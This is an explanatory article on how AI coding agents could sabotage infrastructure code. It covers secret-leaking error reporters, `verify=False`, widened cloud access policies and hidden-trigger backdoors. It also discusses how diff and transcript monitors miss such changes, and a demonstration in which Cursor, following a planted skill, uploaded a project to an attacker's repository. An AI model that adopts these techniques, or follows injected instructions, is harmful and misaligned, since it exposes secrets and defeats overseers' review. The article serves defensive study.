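# Disguised data exfiltration and silently weakened security checks in infrastructure code written by AI agents

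## What are untriggered sabotage and input-triggered backdoors?

Infrastructure code is the code and configuration that builds, deploys, connects or guards software. It includes files that specify which servers and databases a cloud provider should create, settings for the containers that programs run in, pipelines that test and release new versions, and network clients that carry requests between services. AI coding agents now write a growing share of it. These agents are language models with tools for reading and editing files and running commands, and they can work through a whole task with little human help.

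An agent that writes infrastructure code can do deliberate harm in two ways. Untriggered sabotage is a harmful change that takes effect whenever the code runs or the configuration is applied, with no special input. For example, the agent might switch off a security check for everybody. An input-triggered backdoor is hidden program behaviour that appears only when a particular input or condition occurs.

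### Infrastructure code and the people and systems that review it

Much infrastructure code consists of text files that declare what a system should look like, and a tool such as Terraform creates whatever they list. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, point out that a change to these files can open a network path or grant a permission as soon as someone applies it, unlike an ordinary code edit. They collected about 349,000 proposed infrastructure changes from GitHub. Agents accounted for fewer than 100 a month before May 2025, but for 8,057 of roughly 35,400 in May 2026. The agent count includes only changes with some trace of an agent, such as a signature in a commit, so the true figure is probably higher. It also leaves out most build pipelines and container files, because the search covered only provisioning and configuration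 tools.

These changes usually reach a project as pull requests. GitHub's *About pull requests* defines a pull request as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch into another, which collaborators can discuss before the changes become part of the project. The main part of a pull request is the diff, which shows the lines added and removed. Reviewers can also use the title, the description and the rest of the repository.

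The reviewer may be a person, a monitor or both. A monitor is an automated system, usually another language model, that reviews an agent's actions or code and flags what looks harmful. Some monitors read only the diff. Others read the agent's transcript, which records the commands it ran, their output and often its written reasoning. A transcript can show things the diff would not, such as an agent opening a file of passwords shortly before it wrote new logging code. A project that receives a pull request from outside typically has no transcript to read. Companies that run their own agents are more likely to have one. Anthropic, for example, uses its Claude models both to write research code and to monitor the actions of AI agents on its infrastructure, as Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe.

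Review can't be taken for granted, because sometimes nobody else looks at an agent's changes. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, studied merged pull requests from June and July 2025 in fairly popular GitHub projects. Where an agent had changed application and infrastructure code together, between 43.1% and 56.2% of the pull requests were merged without outside review, in a median time of under 31 minutes. These mixed changes made up only about 4.5% of the agents' pull requests, and the data are more than a year old, so they are weak evidence of current practice at any one company.

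### Leaks, disabled checks and loosened sandboxes

Untriggered sabotage in infrastructure code comes in three main kinds. One is the telemetry leak. Telemetry is the logs, metrics, traces and error reports that software sends out about its own running. If an agent adds an error report that sends a secret (a credential such as a password, token or private key) to an outside address, that is exfiltration, the transfer of data to a place where it is not authorised to go. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives an example in which payment code authorises a credit card and then emails the card number to a dishonest developer. The leak happens on every purchase, without the customer doing anything unusual.

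An agent can also disable a check. A program that opens an encrypted connection normally verifies the server's certificate, a document that ties the server's name to its cryptographic key. In Python's popular requests library, the setting `verify=False` turns this off. An agent can just as quietly remove or leave out a permission check, which decides whether a user may perform an action. A removed guard is an existing check that a change deletes or disables, and an omitted guard is a check that new code needed but never got.

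Loosening a sandbox weakens the limits on which files, devices and network addresses a program can reach. In a container's settings, the line `privileged: true` removes most of these limits. Widening an egress rule, which limits the outside addresses a system may contact, has a similar effect on network access. A diff of these settings can mislead because tools combine defaults, inherited values and overrides before anything runs. Security depends on the effective configuration, meaning the settings in force after that combination, and deleting a single innocuous-looking line may change it.

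In all of these cases, the agent can finish the job it was given. *Catching Infrastructure Sabotage When Coding Agents Are Insider Threats* describes an agent that does this while covertly weakening access controls, logging or network boundaries. Tests of the requested feature will pass because the feature works.

### A login service with two kinds of flaw

A small login service illustrates how untriggered sabotage differs from a backdoor. The service takes a username and password and looks up the hash stored for that username, which is a scrambled form of the password that is hard to reverse. It then hashes the password the user typed and lets the user in if the two hashes match.

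Suppose an agent edits the service to return "accepted" before it reaches the comparison. In this open version, any password works for any account. Now suppose the agent instead leaves the comparison alone and adds a condition that accepts one particular twelve-letter username with any password. In this secret-username version, everyone else must still type the right password.

Both have real counterparts. In June 2011, a faulty update at the file-storage company Dropbox created the accidental equivalent of untriggered sabotage. Engadget's *Dropbox security bug temporarily allowed logins without authentication* (2011) reported that for about four hours anybody could enter an account by typing its email address. According to the company statement in Gizmodo's *Dropbox Passwords Were Optional For a Short Time on Sunday*, the update went out at 1:54pm, Dropbox discovered the bug at 5:41pm and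 the fix was live five minutes later. During that time, customers who typed their correct passwords got in as usual and had nothing to complain about. Anyone who tries a wrong password can easily expose an untriggered flaw like this one, but normal use gives people little reason to try one on purpose.

The secret-username version resembles a backdoor that Juniper Networks disclosed in December 2015. The company had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. Part of that code let an attacker bypass the login, as the security firm Rapid7's *CVE-2015-7755* (2015) explains. The secret in this case was a password that worked with any valid username. HD Moore of Rapid7 found it by comparing the patched and unpatched software. IT Security Guru's *Rapid7 Identifies Backdoor Password in JuniperOS Devices* (2015) reports Rapid7's view that the attacker likely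 chose the password to look like a debugging message.

MITRE's *CWE-510* defines a trapdoor as "a hidden piece of code that responds to a special input" and lets its user past the normal security mechanism. An input-triggered backdoor is a slightly broader category, since the hidden behaviour could also be a leak that begins on a certain date.

A little arithmetic shows how far apart the two versions are for a tester who cannot see the code. Let p be the share of forbidden requests that the program wrongly accepts. If the tester tries n forbidden requests at random, the chance of exposing the flaw is

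1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For the open version p is 1, so one wrong password exposes the flaw. For the secret-username version, if the attacker picked twelve lower-case letters at random, there are 26¹² or about 95 quadrillion possible names, and a million random attempts would have about a one in 95 billion chance of finding the right one. Somebody who reads the source code can also notice a strange comparison, and some backdoors are found by luck. *CyberDual* (2026) recounts that an engineer came upon the 2024 backdoor in the xz compression software while investigating slow logins.

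### Is a missing ownership check a backdoor?

Some flaws seem to fit both categories. MITRE's *CWE-862*, the catalogue entry on missing authorisation, includes an example of a bulletin board that lets users send each other private messages. The program checks that the user has logged in, then displays whichever message number the user asks for without checking that the message belongs to that user. Anyone with an account can therefore read everyone's private messages.

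An ownership check that an agent leaves out on purpose counts as untriggered sabotage, even though, as with a backdoor, no harm occurs until an attacker sends a particular kind of input. Here that input is a request with another user's message number. Any such number works because the check is missing for every request, so p in the formula above is again 1. A tester who logs in as Alice and requests any of Bob's messages will expose the flaw on the first attempt, without needing to know a secret.

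Not every test will expose the problem, however. A test suite with a single user account never will, because every request is legitimate. The flaw can also be hard to see when reading the code. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pull request to a real production system in which new code passed a client-supplied identifier to an existing lookup. The lookup, which was in unchanged code outside the diff, did not confirm that the identifier belonged to the current project, so users could access other projects' data.

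Chen and colleagues draw a related distinction, which matches the one between removed and omitted guards. When a change deletes a check, a reviewer can point to the deleted line in the diff. An omitted check leaves no such line, so the reviewer has to show both that the path is unguarded and that it should have a guard, perhaps because a neighbouring function that does the same job has one. Automated tools have trouble with the second step, and MITRE warns that they may raise false alarms about functions that are open to every user by design.

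Some cases fall in between. A check that is off only for requests from one country, or only when a certain environment variable is present, has a trigger, but a much broader one than a secret username. It seems best to think of p as a scale, with the clear cases at its two ends.

### Backdoored programs and backdoored models

The word "backdoor" also has a separate meaning in machine learning. The trigger in the login service is an input to the program, whereas the trigger in a backdoored language model is a phrase in the prompt that changes the code the model writes. An attacker can plant such a trigger by adding poisoned examples to the model's training data.

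*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case in which a phrase in a docstring, the short description at the top of a function, makes a model write code with certificate verification disabled. In another example, from *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), researchers trained a model to write secure code under a "2024" condition and insecure code under a "2025" condition.

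In the docstring case, the phrase influenced the code as the model wrote it, but the finished program contains no trigger and skips certificate verification on every connection. So the model has a backdoor, while the program has an ordinary disabled check. Somebody who reviews the diff has a good chance of spotting the disabled check but won't learn where it came from. Somebody who tests the model without the phrase will find it well behaved. A model with no backdoor can also write a backdoored program, such as a login service with a secret username, if someone asks it to.

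The defences differ accordingly. Le and colleagues study a method that searches the training data for examples whose internal representations in the model stand out from the rest. In their preliminary tests with no defence in place, poisoning 1% of the training data was enough to make the trigger work every time. That result comes from CodeBERT, a small and now old model, summarising code, so it is weak evidence about present-day agents.

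### Where a harmful change can come from

Sabotage is by definition deliberate, but the intent need not be the agent's. The agent may be pursuing an aim of its own that conflicts with what its users want, which researchers call misalignment. It may be following instructions that an attacker hid in text the agent read, such as a web page or bug report, which is called prompt injection. *Stress-testing asynchronous monitoring of AI coding agents*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), names both alongside plain mistakes. Chen and colleagues add a compromised developer account, in which case the agent may have had no part in the change.

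Honest errors are common enough to deserve attention. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo et al., 2026) examined 675 security-related pull requests, drawn from more than 33,000 written by AI agents, and found that they introduced recurring weaknesses, including injection flaws and path traversal (which lets a user reach files outside the intended folder). Deliberate sabotage is presumably a small fraction of insecure changes.

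Each of these causes can produce the same line of code. A saboteur could have written the same diff as Dropbox's faulty update. A wider permission is not suspicious in itself either. Barrak and colleagues estimate that 9.8% of infrastructure pull requests written by humans broaden permissions, presumably mostly because someone needed access. According to MITRE's entry on trapdoors, it is suspected that ordinary weakness categories can often describe malicious code, but nobody has investigated this closely.

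Comments and descriptions don't help much either, because whoever wrote the change also wrote them. Chen and colleagues conclude that a reviewer "cannot infer the author's intent" and should check every claim in the pull request against the code itself. Evidence about the cause has to come from other sources, such as the agent's transcript, the text it had read or the account's login records. A monitor that sees only the diff can still judge whether a change is dangerous, which is often what matters most before a merge.

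### Miss rate and false positive rate

Two rates measure how well a monitor does this. The miss rate, which some papers call the "false-negative rate", is the share of harmful changes that the monitor does not flag. The false positive rate is the share of harmless changes that it does flag.

A miss rate means little without the false positive rate. A monitor that flags every change has a miss rate of zero, but it is useless because people must then review every change by hand. Most monitors give each change a suspicion score and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so the miss rate never rises and the false positive rate never falls. The monitor's operator can therefore get almost any miss rate by accepting enough false positives.

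If all 8,057 agent-written pull requests of May 2026 were harmless, a monitor with a 1% false positive rate would flag about 81 of them. At 10%, it would flag about 806, and reviewers who face that many false alarms may well stop reading them carefully.

Fair comparisons therefore fix one rate and compare the other. *Catching Infrastructure Sabotage* compares two monitors of infrastructure changes, both at a false positive rate of 1%. A simple monitor that reads the diff misses 11.6% of sabotage, while one that also receives a computed summary of how the change affects security misses 3.5%. These percentages cover only sabotage that succeeded and fell within the study's scope, so they exclude failed attacks.

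The choice of harmless changes matters just as much. Chen and colleagues measure false positives on 50 harmless pull requests, each of which contains the complete fix for a harmful counterpart. These are hard cases because they touch the same sensitive code, and a reviewer might raise fewer false alarms on everyday changes. The set is also too small to establish a false positive rate as low as 1%, since each wrongly blocked pull request adds two percentage points.

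## How does telemetry code leak secrets?

Telemetry code has to collect data and send it elsewhere, so a leak can look much like the legitimate code around it. Developers rely on logs and error reports to work out why a program failed on a machine they cannot see. More detail usually helps them, so an agent has a plausible reason to include almost any data.

### The four-step path of a leak

A secret typically leaves a program in four steps:

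1. The code reads the secret from an environment variable (a named setting that a program receives when it starts), a header on a web request or a configuration file.
2. The code copies the secret into a larger object, such as a record of everything known about the current request.
3. The code passes that object to a logging or reporting function.
4. The function sends the object to a destination, such as the company's log server or an outside address.

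Legitimate programs do all of this constantly. A payment service has to read its database password to connect to the database. Gathering details in one object saves developers from passing many separate values, and logging the object makes failures easier to diagnose. Most companies also send logs to another machine so the logs survive a crash.

Whether telemetry code leaks a secret depends on both the data and its destination. A program may send a database password to the database and a crash description to the log server, but it should not send the password to the log server. A reviewer therefore has to know both what an object contains and where it is sent, and a diff may show neither. Once the password has been copied into an object, the line that sends it may mention only `context` or `request`. The destination is often set in a configuration file that the change does not touch. Data-flow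 analysis, which traces values through a program, can help connect the password to its destination.

Most programs also already have much of the code needed to leak a secret, so a saboteur only needs to make a small change. The saboteur can add one field to a context object that a service already logs, or, if the service keeps detailed logs on a well-protected server, change the server's address so that the logs go elsewhere.

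Environment variables are a particularly rich source of secrets because they often hold credentials for several services at once, and a program normally passes them on to any program it starts. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that reading them leaves no trace of file access, unlike opening a file of passwords. A defender who watches for suspicious file reads would miss this.

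Even ordinary data can be a problem if it goes to the wrong place. OSV's *Malicious code in mcp-server-postgres (npm)* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, describes a package that imitated the name of an official database tool. When installed, the package sent the computer's name, the working folder, the operating system and some version numbers to a fixed outside address. Plenty of legitimate software collects the same details. The address contained the words "canary-log", so this may have been an experiment, but the people who installed the package had not agreed to send anything there.

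### An error reporter that attaches the whole environment

Suppose a company asks an agent to add error reporting to its payment service. The agent writes a function that runs whenever a payment fails unexpectedly. The function collects the error and the line where it occurred, then uses `dict(os.environ)` to attach a copy of every environment variable. The agent could easily defend this choice, since crashes often depend on settings. The table lists four variables such a service might have.

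| Variable | What it holds | Leaky report | Correct report |
|---|---|---|---|
| `APP_VERSION` | The release number | Sent | Sent |
| `REGION` | The data centre's location | Sent | Sent |
| `DATABASE_URL` | The database's address, with a username and password inside it | Sent | Left out |
| `PAYMENT_API_KEY` | A key that lets the service charge cards | Sent | Left out |

The correct version would include only variables listed by name in the code, along with the error type, the function and line number, the time, and a random request number that lets a developer look up the payment in a better-protected system.

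Sending only variables on a permitted list is safer than sending everything except variables whose names contain words like "password", "secret" or "key". With a permitted list, a new secret isn't sent unless someone deliberately adds its variable to the list. The name filter would catch `PAYMENT_API_KEY` but miss `DATABASE_URL`, which contains a password but has none of those words in its name. It would also leak any new secret stored under a name the filter doesn't match.

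The correct version still needs care with free text. If a connection fails, a database library may include the full address, with the password, in its error message. Sending only the error type avoids this but makes the report less useful.

Tests are unlikely to distinguish the two versions. Both pass a test that causes an error and checks that a report arrives, unless the test also inspects the report's contents. A test suite that never causes an unexpected error won't run the function at all. Any unexpected error triggers the leak, so the secrets go out the first time something goes wrong in production.

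### Outside addresses and approved logging services

If a telemetry report containing secrets goes to an address that an attacker controls, the attacker has the secrets at once. But the address has to appear somewhere, perhaps in the code, a configuration file or the network's records, and an egress rule may block the connection.

If the report goes to the company's usual logging service, there is no new address to notice and nothing for an egress rule to block. But everyone who can search the logs can now find the password. If five people are allowed to see the production database password and 400 employees and contractors can search the logs, the error reporter has exposed it to up to 395 people who should not have it. This is still exfiltration, because the company approved the service for logs, not passwords. The password also stays there for as long as the company keeps the logs and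 their backups, so someone has to replace the password as well as remove the faulty line.

A saboteur who leaks secrets through the approved service needs an accomplice who can read the logs. But the change is much easier to pass off as a mistake, because careless developers do the same thing.

Some leaks go to the wrong account on a familiar service. *PromptLogger*, a report from the security company Mitiga, describes six cases from public repositories in which instruction files for coding agents caused the agents to record data and send it out. These files are plain text that an agent reads automatically when it starts work. The data included users' prompts, environment variables and access tokens, and the destinations included the messaging app Telegram and Pipedream, a service that receives web requests and passes them on. Many companies use services like these legitimately, so a reviewer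 who recognises the name still has to check whose account receives the data.

Six cases show that people do this, but not how common it is. Mitiga's *AI Agent Supply-Chain Malware in Instruction Files* (2026) describes a scan of more than 50,000 files, including test samples that Mitiga generated. The scanner checks for "secret leakage through logging or telemetry-shaped instructions", but Mitiga gives no count for this class and did not measure whether anyone had exploited what it found.

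### Exfiltration in malicious Python packages

Better counts exist for openly malicious software. *Unveiling Malicious Logic* (Ryan, Ifti and colleagues, 2025) studied 370 packages that attackers had uploaded to PyPI, the main public index of Python software. The sample, drawn at random from a registry that then held 9,536 malicious packages, contained 833 Python files and 90,527 lines of code.

The first author reviewed the code by hand, described each malicious passage and grouped the descriptions into 47 indicators of seven types. This produced 2,962 labels, each attached to particular lines. To check the results, the first and second authors independently labelled 37 of the packages. Their agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but the labels on the other 333 packages rest mostly on one person's judgement.

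Exfiltration is one of the seven types and accounts for 174 labels, or about 6% of the total.

| Category | Definition | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | Sends selected sensitive values, such as passwords, keys or tokens | 114 |
| File exfiltration | Sends whole files, such as documents or configuration files | 15 |
| DNS tunnelling | Hides data in DNS requests, the lookups that turn website names into network addresses | 3 |
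| Webhook exfiltration | Sends data through chat services such as Slack, Discord or Telegram | 6 |
| Suspicious domain exfiltration | Sends data to an address already linked to malicious activity | 36 |

Data and file exfiltration depend on what leaves the machine, while the other three categories depend on the route it takes. A password sent through Telegram could fit either description, so the counts are only a rough guide to how often each form appears.

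One example of data exfiltration that Ryan and colleagues print is similar to the faulty error reporter. In four short statements, the code copies the whole environment, encodes it as a string of letters and digits, appends the string to a Pipedream web address, and visits that address. Malicious passages in the sample averaged 2.17 lines per label, so a leak can take up little space in a diff.

Error suppression was the most common single indicator, with 384 labels. Code that suppresses errors ignores failures so that nothing alerts the user. This is a weak warning sign by itself, because legitimate telemetry code often ignores failures too, so that a failed error report doesn't crash a payment service, for example.

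These packages are probably easier to spot than sabotage by a coding agent would be. Everything in the registry had already been caught, and 86% of the labels were in `setup.py`, a file that runs during installation and has little reason to contact unfamiliar servers. An agent that adds telemetry to a company's own service can put the leak where people expect outgoing data. It can also send the data to a new address that isn't on any list of malicious addresses.

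### Codecov, 2021

The company Codecov measures how much of a program's code its tests run. Codecov's customers ran a script called the Bash Uploader in their continuous integration (CI) systems, which automatically build and test new code. The genuine script already read settings from the CI environment, gathered test reports and uploaded them to Codecov.

Codecov's *Bash Uploader Security Update* (2021) explains that an attacker changed one line of the uploader. The new line ran `env`, which lists every environment variable, and sent the output to an outside server along with the address of the customer's code repository. It limited the upload to half a second and ended in `|| true`, which makes a failed command count as a success, so the customer's build would continue normally even if the theft failed.

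*Codecov Discloses Supply Chain Compromise* (Barnard and Condon, 2021) lists what an attacker might find in such an environment, including Amazon cloud keys, deployment keys, passwords and authentication tokens. Barnard and Condon wrote it for Rapid7, which turned out to be a victim itself. Security Magazine reported that the attackers had accessed some of Rapid7's source code.

The leak lasted from 31 January to 1 April 2021. Codecov counted 108 separate windows in which the altered script was in place, and customers who downloaded it at other times received a clean copy. A customer discovered the change after finding that the script's checksum, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, did not match the one Codecov published on GitHub. Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021) acknowledges that the company had always offered this check but had not properly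 documented how to do it. Customers learned of the breach on 15 April. CISA's *Codecov Releases New Detections for Supply Chain Compromise* (2021), an alert from the American government's cybersecurity agency, gives the same dates and adds that Codecov released a partial list of the stolen variables on 29 April.

The Codecov case is poor evidence about code review, because the malicious change never went through a pull request. The attacker found a storage key inside a software image that Codecov distributed publicly, and used it to change the copy of the script that customers downloaded. Someone reading the script might well have noticed `env` next to an unfamiliar numeric address, but it kept working normally and the change went unreported for two months.

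### postmark-mcp, 2025

Postmark delivers email for other companies' software. In September 2025, a developer published the package postmark-mcp on npm, the main registry of JavaScript software. It was a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, a program that lets an AI assistant use an outside tool, in this case to send email. Postmark was not involved and called the package an impersonation.

The security company Koi found that the developer had copied Postmark's genuine code and, in version 1.0.16, added one line that put an outside address in the BCC field of every email. This sent the developer a hidden copy. The emails were supposed to go out, and only the extra recipient was wrong. An assistant using the tool would be told, correctly, that its email had been sent.

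Koi's automated system flagged the change in behaviour, and its researchers then read the code. Koi sells this kind of detection, and some of its claims about the damage look doubtful. Koi describes a tool that won users' trust over 15 clean versions, and it warns of leaks that run for months. According to The Hacker News (2025), however, the developer first uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version two days later. The article puts total downloads at 1,643, while Koi reports 1,500 a week. Koi's estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day also assumes that a fifth of weekly downloads were in active use and that each organisation using the tool sent 10 to 50 emails a day.

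OSV's *Malicious code in postmark-mcp (npm)* (2025) appeared on 26 September, nine days after the malicious release. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but existing installations would keep sending hidden copies of emails until users removed the package.

### Mitiga's codebase demonstration, 2026

A coding agent can also carry out a leak itself, without anyone installing a malicious program. Mitiga's *007* describes a demonstration with Cursor, an AI code editor. Li and colleagues date the demonstration to February 2026. The researchers wrote a skill, which is a set of reusable instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. It combined real guidance on writing software tests with instructions to copy the whole project to a public repository that stood in for an attacker's.

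Cursor did not fully comply on the first run. After the researchers revised the skill with Cursor's help, the agent wrote good tests, uploaded the project and gave the user a tidy summary of its work. The user had to respond only four times. Mitiga reports no success rate over repeated trials, so the demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how reliably.

Cursor's `skill-audit.log` file was empty after two runs. The agent did leave traces in the receiving repository, where it had created a branch and opened a pull request. But the victim would have no reason to look there, and a connection to GitHub is unremarkable on a developer's computer. Li and colleagues argue that a fuller log of actions would not be enough, because the agent was doing what its instructions asked. A defender would also need to know which files a testing skill should read and where it should send them.

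Li and colleagues write that Mitiga published the skill in a public catalogue and inflated its ratings. Mitiga describes this only as something an attacker could do, and its first-hand account seems more reliable.

Attackers have since used the same route in a real campaign. Li and colleagues recount a report by the security firm Zenity Labs of a malicious skill that collected cloud credentials, package-manager tokens and other secrets from developers' computers and CI systems throughout July 2026. The skill was installed more than 1.7 million times, though the number of victims may differ. The hosting platforms removed it within twelve hours of hearing about it, but copies remained in other repositories and on machines where it was already installed.

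## What is lost when a certificate or permission check is switched off?

An agent that switches off a certificate or permission check creates an opening for an attacker, such as an impostor on the network or someone who has stolen a service's credentials. The harm depends on whether anyone uses that opening, whereas a leaky error reporter sends secrets out of the system by itself.

### What a client verifies before it trusts a server

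When a program opens an address that begins with `https`, it uses Transport Layer Security (TLS), the standard protocol for encrypted connections, which many people still call by its older name, SSL. The server sends the program, called the client, a certificate. This file contains the server's name, its public key, the dates between which it is valid, and the signature of the organisation that issued it. The server must also prove that it holds the matching private key. The two sides then agree on keys to encrypt the rest of the conversation.

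Encryption gives little protection if the client is connected to the wrong server. *The Most Dangerous Code in the World* (Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues, 2012) describes the attacker that a client has to guard against. The attacker controls a Wi-Fi access point, a router or the network's DNS lookups, and can therefore redirect the client to their own server. They can't forge signatures and don't have the real server's private key.

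To keep such an impostor out, the client first checks the certificate's chain of signatures. Every client has a list of trusted certificate authorities. An authority on the list usually signs the certificate of an intermediate authority, which signs the server's certificate, and the client verifies each signature up to an authority on its list. Without this check, an impostor can use a certificate for `bank.example` that they made and signed themselves in seconds with free software. The name will be correct, and the impostor will hold the matching private key because they generated it.

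The client also checks that the name in the certificate matches the server it is trying to reach. Trusted authorities issue certificates to anyone who controls a domain, including criminals. If a client verifies the chain but not the name, an impostor can register any domain, get a valid certificate for it, and use that certificate to pose as a bank.

The client then checks that the current date falls between the certificate's start and end dates. Losing only this check is less serious, since an impostor would still need an expired certificate with the right name and its private key. But thieves do steal private keys, and someone who sells a domain may keep a certificate for it. The end date limits how long they can use the certificate. Authorities can revoke a certificate early, but libraries such as OpenSSL need the application to supply a list of revoked certificates. None of the applications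 that Georgiev and colleagues analysed supplied one, so the end date was often the only limit.

### Why `verify=False` causes no visible failure

Setting `verify=False` in Python's requests library turns off all three checks. Suppose a payment service uses this setting when it sends card details to `payments.example`. Normally, the service reaches the genuine server and sends the card details encrypted, and the payment goes through. The genuine server's certificate would have passed the checks, so a test that contacts only that server gives the same result whether they are on or off.

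Suppose an impostor redirects the connection and presents a home-made certificate. The service accepts it and encrypts the card details with keys it shares with the impostor. The impostor decrypts the details, opens a second connection to the real server, forwards the request and passes back the reply. Both connections are encrypted, and the customer gets a receipt as usual.

An impostor in this position can also change the data that passes through. If a build script downloads a program with `verify=False`, the impostor can substitute a different program, which will run inside the company's build system. This could do far more damage than stealing one customer's card number.

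The setting leaves one trace at runtime, a warning from the requests library about an unverified request. People can easily miss the warning in a long log, and another line of code can suppress it. A diff that adds both the setting and that line deserves more suspicion, although honest developers silence the warning too.

The impostor also has to be on the network path, which is hard to achieve between two machines in a private data centre. This limits the harm but gives an agent a plausible excuse for switching off the check. Companies often sign certificates for internal servers with their own certificate authority, which clients don't trust by default, so a new connection fails with a certificate error. Setting `verify=False` makes the error go away. A developer can also fix it safely, with almost as little code, by setting `verify` to the path of a file that contains the company authority's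 certificate, so a reviewer can reasonably ask why the developer didn't do this.

### The 2012 study of certificate checks outside browsers

Browser makers had spent years finding and fixing faults in their certificate checks. Georgiev and colleagues examined other software that relied on these checks, including cloud management tools, payment libraries, chat programs and mobile apps.

The researchers altered DNS records on their own network so that each program connected to an old laptop posing as the real server. The laptop offered a self-signed certificate with the correct server name, a self-signed certificate with a wrong name, and a valid certificate that a trusted authority had issued for a different domain, AllYourSSLAreBelongTo.us. Accepting the first meant that a program had failed to verify the certificate chain, and accepting the third meant that it had failed to verify the server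 name. The researchers did not test expired certificates. When a program accepted any of the three, they read its source code, or reverse-engineered it if the source was unavailable, to find out why.

Amazon's Java library for managing cloud servers accepted bad certificates, as did payment code from Amazon and PayPal, several shopping-cart programs and the Android app of Chase, a large American bank. Anyone with a malicious Wi-Fi access point could have collected Chase customers' usernames and passwords. ACRA, an Android library that sent crash reports to a Google document, also accepted bad certificates, so an impostor could have read those reports even though the app was sending them to the right address.

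The TLS libraries mostly worked, but developers misused them. The transfer library curl had a true-or-false setting for checking the certificate chain and another setting for checking the hostname, which could be 0, 1 or 2. Only 2 checked that the name on the certificate matched the hostname. PayPal's payment code had both checks turned off. In April 2012 PayPal released a correction that set both to `TRUE`, but curl read the hostname setting as 1, so the program still accepted a certificate with the wrong name. A reviewer would probably have taken this change for a security improvement.

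Georgiev and colleagues called curl's interface "almost perversely bad". Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote on the project's mailing list that the three-value option seemed to be the only reason for the remark (Stenberg, 2012). The project later changed the option so that setting it to 1 no longer weakens the check.

Other programs inherited the problem from libraries they used. Version 3 of Apache HttpClient, a widely used Java library, did not compare the name on a certificate with the name of the server, and neither did the programs built on it. A corrected version had been available for several years, but popular software still shipped with the old one. A connection could therefore be insecure even when the developer's own code was correct.

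Some developers had turned certificate checks off. Georgiev and colleagues found forum posts in which programmers thanked one another for instructions on doing this, and a comment in one shopping cart's code where a developer justified it as necessary for compatibility with some Windows servers. They also concluded that developers had tested many of these programs only with the genuine server's certificate.

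The study shows that serious companies made these mistakes in code that handled money. It can't show how common the mistakes were, because it reports programs that failed but gives no failure rate for all software of the same kind.

### How common is disabled verification now?

In *Okara*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran 37,349 popular Android apps, in the versions available in March 2025, and intercepted their connections with the same two kinds of bad certificate, one from an untrusted authority and one with the wrong name. In 8,374 of the apps (22.4%), at least one connection accepted a bad certificate.

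The rate was much higher for AppChina, a Chinese app store (39.4%), than for Google Play (3.2%). Google Play has long refused apps with some kinds of unsafe certificate code, which may explain part of the gap. These are percentages of apps. Only 5.3% of all the connections were vulnerable, and most of the affected apps verified certificates properly on some connections but not on others.

The scan probably missed some flawed apps. It explored each app by tapping at random. In a trial on 100 apps, this method found 58% to 74% of the vulnerable apps researchers had found by hand.

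Among 100 popular apps already known to be vulnerable, 39 exposed a login or registration connection and 27 exposed a connection that delivered program code. In another sample of 100 vulnerable apps, the median app had the flaw for 1,384 days, nearly four years, and only 13% of the apps fixed it during the period studied. Yang and colleagues don't separate human code from AI code, but the age of the flaws suggests that people wrote most of the vulnerable code.

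There is less data on AI-written code. Rabbi and colleagues collected 675 security-related pull requests from AI agents and scanned each project before and after the change with Semgrep, a tool that searches code for known patterns. It reported 853 new problems. At least five were certificate validation errors, and those five were all in pull requests by the Cursor agent that nobody had yet accepted or rejected. There were at most 14 such errors, the count for the tenth most common type, so they made up between 0.6% and 1.6% of the new problems.

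*Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) gives only a loose upper limit on the share of AI-generated files with detectable disabled verification. It covers 7,117 GitHub files whose comments credited an AI tool, mostly ChatGPT. The scanner CodeQL found a recognised security weakness of any kind in 12.1% of them. These weaknesses fell into 77 types, so the share with detectable disabled verification must be much smaller unless that type dominated.

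These figures can't show whether agents disable verification more often than people do. Yang and colleagues counted apps that accepted a bad certificate while running, whereas the other two studies counted patterns in source code, some of which may never run. Rabbi and colleagues also chose pull requests about security, where an agent may have been more careful than usual. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same networking tasks and test the resulting code with bad certificates.

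### A small access policy before and after a change

Permission checks have a similar weakness, because legitimate use rarely reveals that one has gone. Cloud providers decide what each person or program may do by consulting access policies. In Amazon's cloud, a policy contains statements that allow or deny certain actions on certain resources. The basic rule for a request r is:

r succeeds = (at least one allow statement matches r) and (no deny statement matches r).

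A request that matches no statement fails, and the order of the statements doesn't matter. Organisation-wide limits and policies attached to the resource can also affect the outcome, but we assume here that there are none.

Suppose a reporting service reads files from a storage area called `company-data`, which also holds the payroll. Its policy has two statements:

- Allow `s3:GetObject` on `company-data/*`
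- Deny `s3:*` on `company-data/payroll/*`

`s3` is Amazon's storage system, `GetObject` means reading a file, and an asterisk matches anything. The service can read every file outside the payroll folder, but cannot change or delete any of them.

An agent might replace the single action `s3:GetObject` in the allow statement with the wildcard `s3:*`. It could also narrow the deny statement from `s3:*` to `s3:DeleteObject`, perhaps explaining that the statement exists to protect payroll files from deletion.

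| Request | Original policy | Wildcard only | Narrowed deny only | Both edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a report | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Delete a report | Refused | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
| Read a payroll file | Refused | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |
| Overwrite a payroll file | Refused | Refused | Refused | Allowed |
| Delete a payroll file | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |

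The service only needs to read reports, and every version of the policy allows that. If a policy grants too little, the service fails and somebody complains, but excess permissions have no effect until someone misuses the service or steals its credentials.

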